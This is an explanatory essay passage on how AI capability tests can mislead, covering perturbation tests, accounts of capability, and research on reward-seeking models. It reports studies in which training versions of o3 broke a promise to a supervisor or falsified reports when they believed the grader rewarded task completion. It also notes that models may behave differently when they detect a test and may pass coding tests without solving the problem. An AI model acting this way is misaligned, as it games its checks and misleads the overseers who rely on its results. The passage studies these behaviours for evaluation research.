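The theorem requires that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Deciding whether to take an umbrella meets this condition, because the decision doesn't change the weather, and so do most classification tasks. A robot doesn't meet it, because its moves change its position, and neither does a game-playing agent. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover most of the agents that perturbation tests are for.

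It also requires that some change in the environment alters the best decision. If carrying the umbrella were always best, an agent could have zero regret without having learned anything about rain. This is also why testers need sensitivity tests. Even when this condition holds, there are rare exceptions. For example, a variable that changes how much an outcome varies, but not its average, may not affect the agent's choices.

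The most demanding condition is low regret under every mixture of local interventions, and there are infinitely many mixtures. If a tester tries only q = 0 and q = 0.5 and the agent makes the best choice both times, the tester learns only that the natural chance of rain is below 40%. Trying 0.2 and 0.3 narrows it to between about 14% and 25%. But an agent that had stored the right choice for each tested value would also pass. To rule this out, the tester has to assume that the agent would choose well at untested values too, which is what a test suite is supposed to establish.

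### Capability as success in possible conditions

*Deflating Deflationism* describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other instructors. Perhaps the tutor had been reusing questions and the student had memorised the answers. Before anyone else set a test, the student's record was excellent, even though the student could not do sums that the tutor had never set.

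Many philosophers therefore think of a capability as a fact about what would happen, including in situations that never arise. Harding and Sharadin, in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), propose roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On this view, a refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the capability, because the model didn't "try". A run of passes is evidence of the capability, but the capability also covers conditions the tester didn't sample.

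Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a similar idea to distinguish table look-up from representation, the use of an internal stand-in for some feature of the world. On this account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it makes robust behaviour possible, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Robust behaviour is insensitive to minor changes in surrounding conditions, including conditions the system never meets.

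The information is a measurable quantity, the mutual information between two variables:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is what remains once Y is known. If the robot's drop-off point is equally likely to be on any of four squares, the uncertainty is 2 bits. An internal signal that distinguishes only the two left squares from the two right ones leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit. If the drop-off point never moves, there is no uncertainty to remove and every signal carries 0 bits. Even a tester with full access to the network therefore has to vary the drop-off point to find out whether the robot represents it.

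To check that the robot uses such a signal, the tester can alter the signal and see whether the robot's behaviour changes to match. Beckmann and colleagues did this by writing an intersection into the taxi model's internal activity, and the model then chose turns that suited that intersection.

Yetman doesn't define representation by success, because a person who always holds a map the wrong way round fails as reliably as someone who holds it correctly succeeds. Similarly, a robot that always leaves parcels two squares to the left of the drop-off point, wherever that point is, fails every variant of the test, but its consistent error is good evidence that it is tracking the drop-off point.

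#### Which conditions are relevant?

If a capability is defined as success across conditions, someone still has to decide which conditions count. A driver who crashes while blindfolded can still drive, but one who crashes whenever it rains arguably can't. Many cases fall between these two, and there is no general rule for deciding them.

People and machines differ in what disturbs them, so limiting the conditions to minor changes doesn't settle the matter either. Shifting an Atari screen by one pixel looks trivial to a person, but in Korkmaz's test on Bank Heist it removed nearly all of an agent's score.

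Requiring success in every case would be too strict even for people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. *Deflating Deflationism* uses such examples to argue that a predictable failure in one kind of situation needn't mean the capacity is missing. The standard has to be reliable success, so testers have to decide how many failures to tolerate and in which situations.

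A tester can make both decisions in the written claim, but then a pass supports only the capability that the claim describes. One tester may find that the delivery robot can deliver on an empty floor, and another that it can't deliver on a floor with trolleys. These findings are compatible, but they will seem to conflict if both testers report on "the ability to deliver parcels".

### What all the variants share

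Even after settling on the relevant conditions, a tester can't tell whether an agent has learned the task or relies on something that stays the same in every variant. For example, testing the CoinRun agents on another 100,000 levels with the coin at the far right would not have revealed that they had learned the wrong goal.

A grader, which is a program or another model, usually scores a language-model agent's work in both training and testing. The grader normally rewards what the user wants, so an agent that tries to help the user and an agent that tries to get a high score will do the same things. Testers can reword the requests, break the tools or rename the actions more easily than they can change the grader, but these changes won't distinguish the two agents, because the grader still rewards what the user wants in every variant.

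Researchers call the second disposition reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score through actions the designers didn't intend. A simple game-playing program can hack its reward without any concept of a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might see that it could cheat on a programming task by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, expect graders to notice, and write a proper solution instead. It passes without cheating, but it might have cheated if it had expected the graders not to notice.

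Developers can usually correct a wrong goal by adding training situations where pursuing it lowers the reward, as they did by moving the coin. This may not work for reward-seeking. The grader's verdict is the reward, so a model that correctly predicts the verdict never gets less reward by following it.

### Making the grader and the user disagree

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour followed. In one experiment they took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy learned that graders prefer a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python and that users prefer explicit loops. The other learned the reverse.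 If R is the share of programs that use the compact style, the measure is

R(grader prefers compact, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer compact).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. Stating only the grader's preference would have made the result ambiguous, since a helpful model might assume that users want the same thing. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured the compact style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted that style.

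Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which is one reason the researchers taught these beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, it showed the version trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. The original model favoured the grader even before this training, so a change in the measure is easier to interpret than its absolute level.

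#### Promises and graders

They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reward training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the work. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

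| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time. A tester who saw only those runs would have reported that the model was largely honest. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed by falsifying reports.

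In the early version, training on either set of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, possibly because the documents discussed honesty so much. In the late version, the rate stayed near its original level when the model believed that the grader rewarded completion, so the gap between the two beliefs comes almost entirely from the drop under the opposite belief.

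The results for programming style support the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues tested four stages of training on 14 sets of tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little when two of those three conflicted with each other, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

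These figures describe training versions without safety training, mostly in programming settings. They don't show how often a released model passes its tests to please a grader.

### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

More varied training made agents less brittle in Amidar, on the Manhattan taxi routes and in CoinRun. Varied training may also encourage reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost any training environment, unlike a trick that works in only one.

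*Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about the grader or relies on skills specific to the environment, and training makes the more successful approach more common. In the standard equation for selection of this kind, if x is the share of attempts that use grader-reasoning, and a and b are the average rewards of the two approaches, then

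rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(a − b).

Even a rare approach spreads during training if it scores higher than the alternative. But reasoning about the grader and the skill specific to an environment both improve with practice, and both can eventually reach a perfect score. In a single environment, the local skill gets most of the practice at first, so it may catch up before reasoning about the grader has spread. With many environments, success at reasoning about the grader in one also makes that approach more common and more skilful in the others. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over.

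This result assumes that grader-reasoning starts with an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the local skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other, which *Physics of RL* acknowledges is probably unrealistic. A commenter on the post points out that arithmetic also transfers widely and isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favour any strategy that works in many environments, and the competence the developer wanted may be such a strategy.

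Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common during reward training. Researchers can use it to test arguments like this one quantitatively. If varied training does favour reward-seeking, passing a wide range of variants is good evidence against narrow shortcuts but only weak evidence against reward-seeking.

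Reward training doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 finding with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result. But a tester can't assume that a model is reward-seeking just because it has been through reward training, and would have to compare that model before and after the training to find out.
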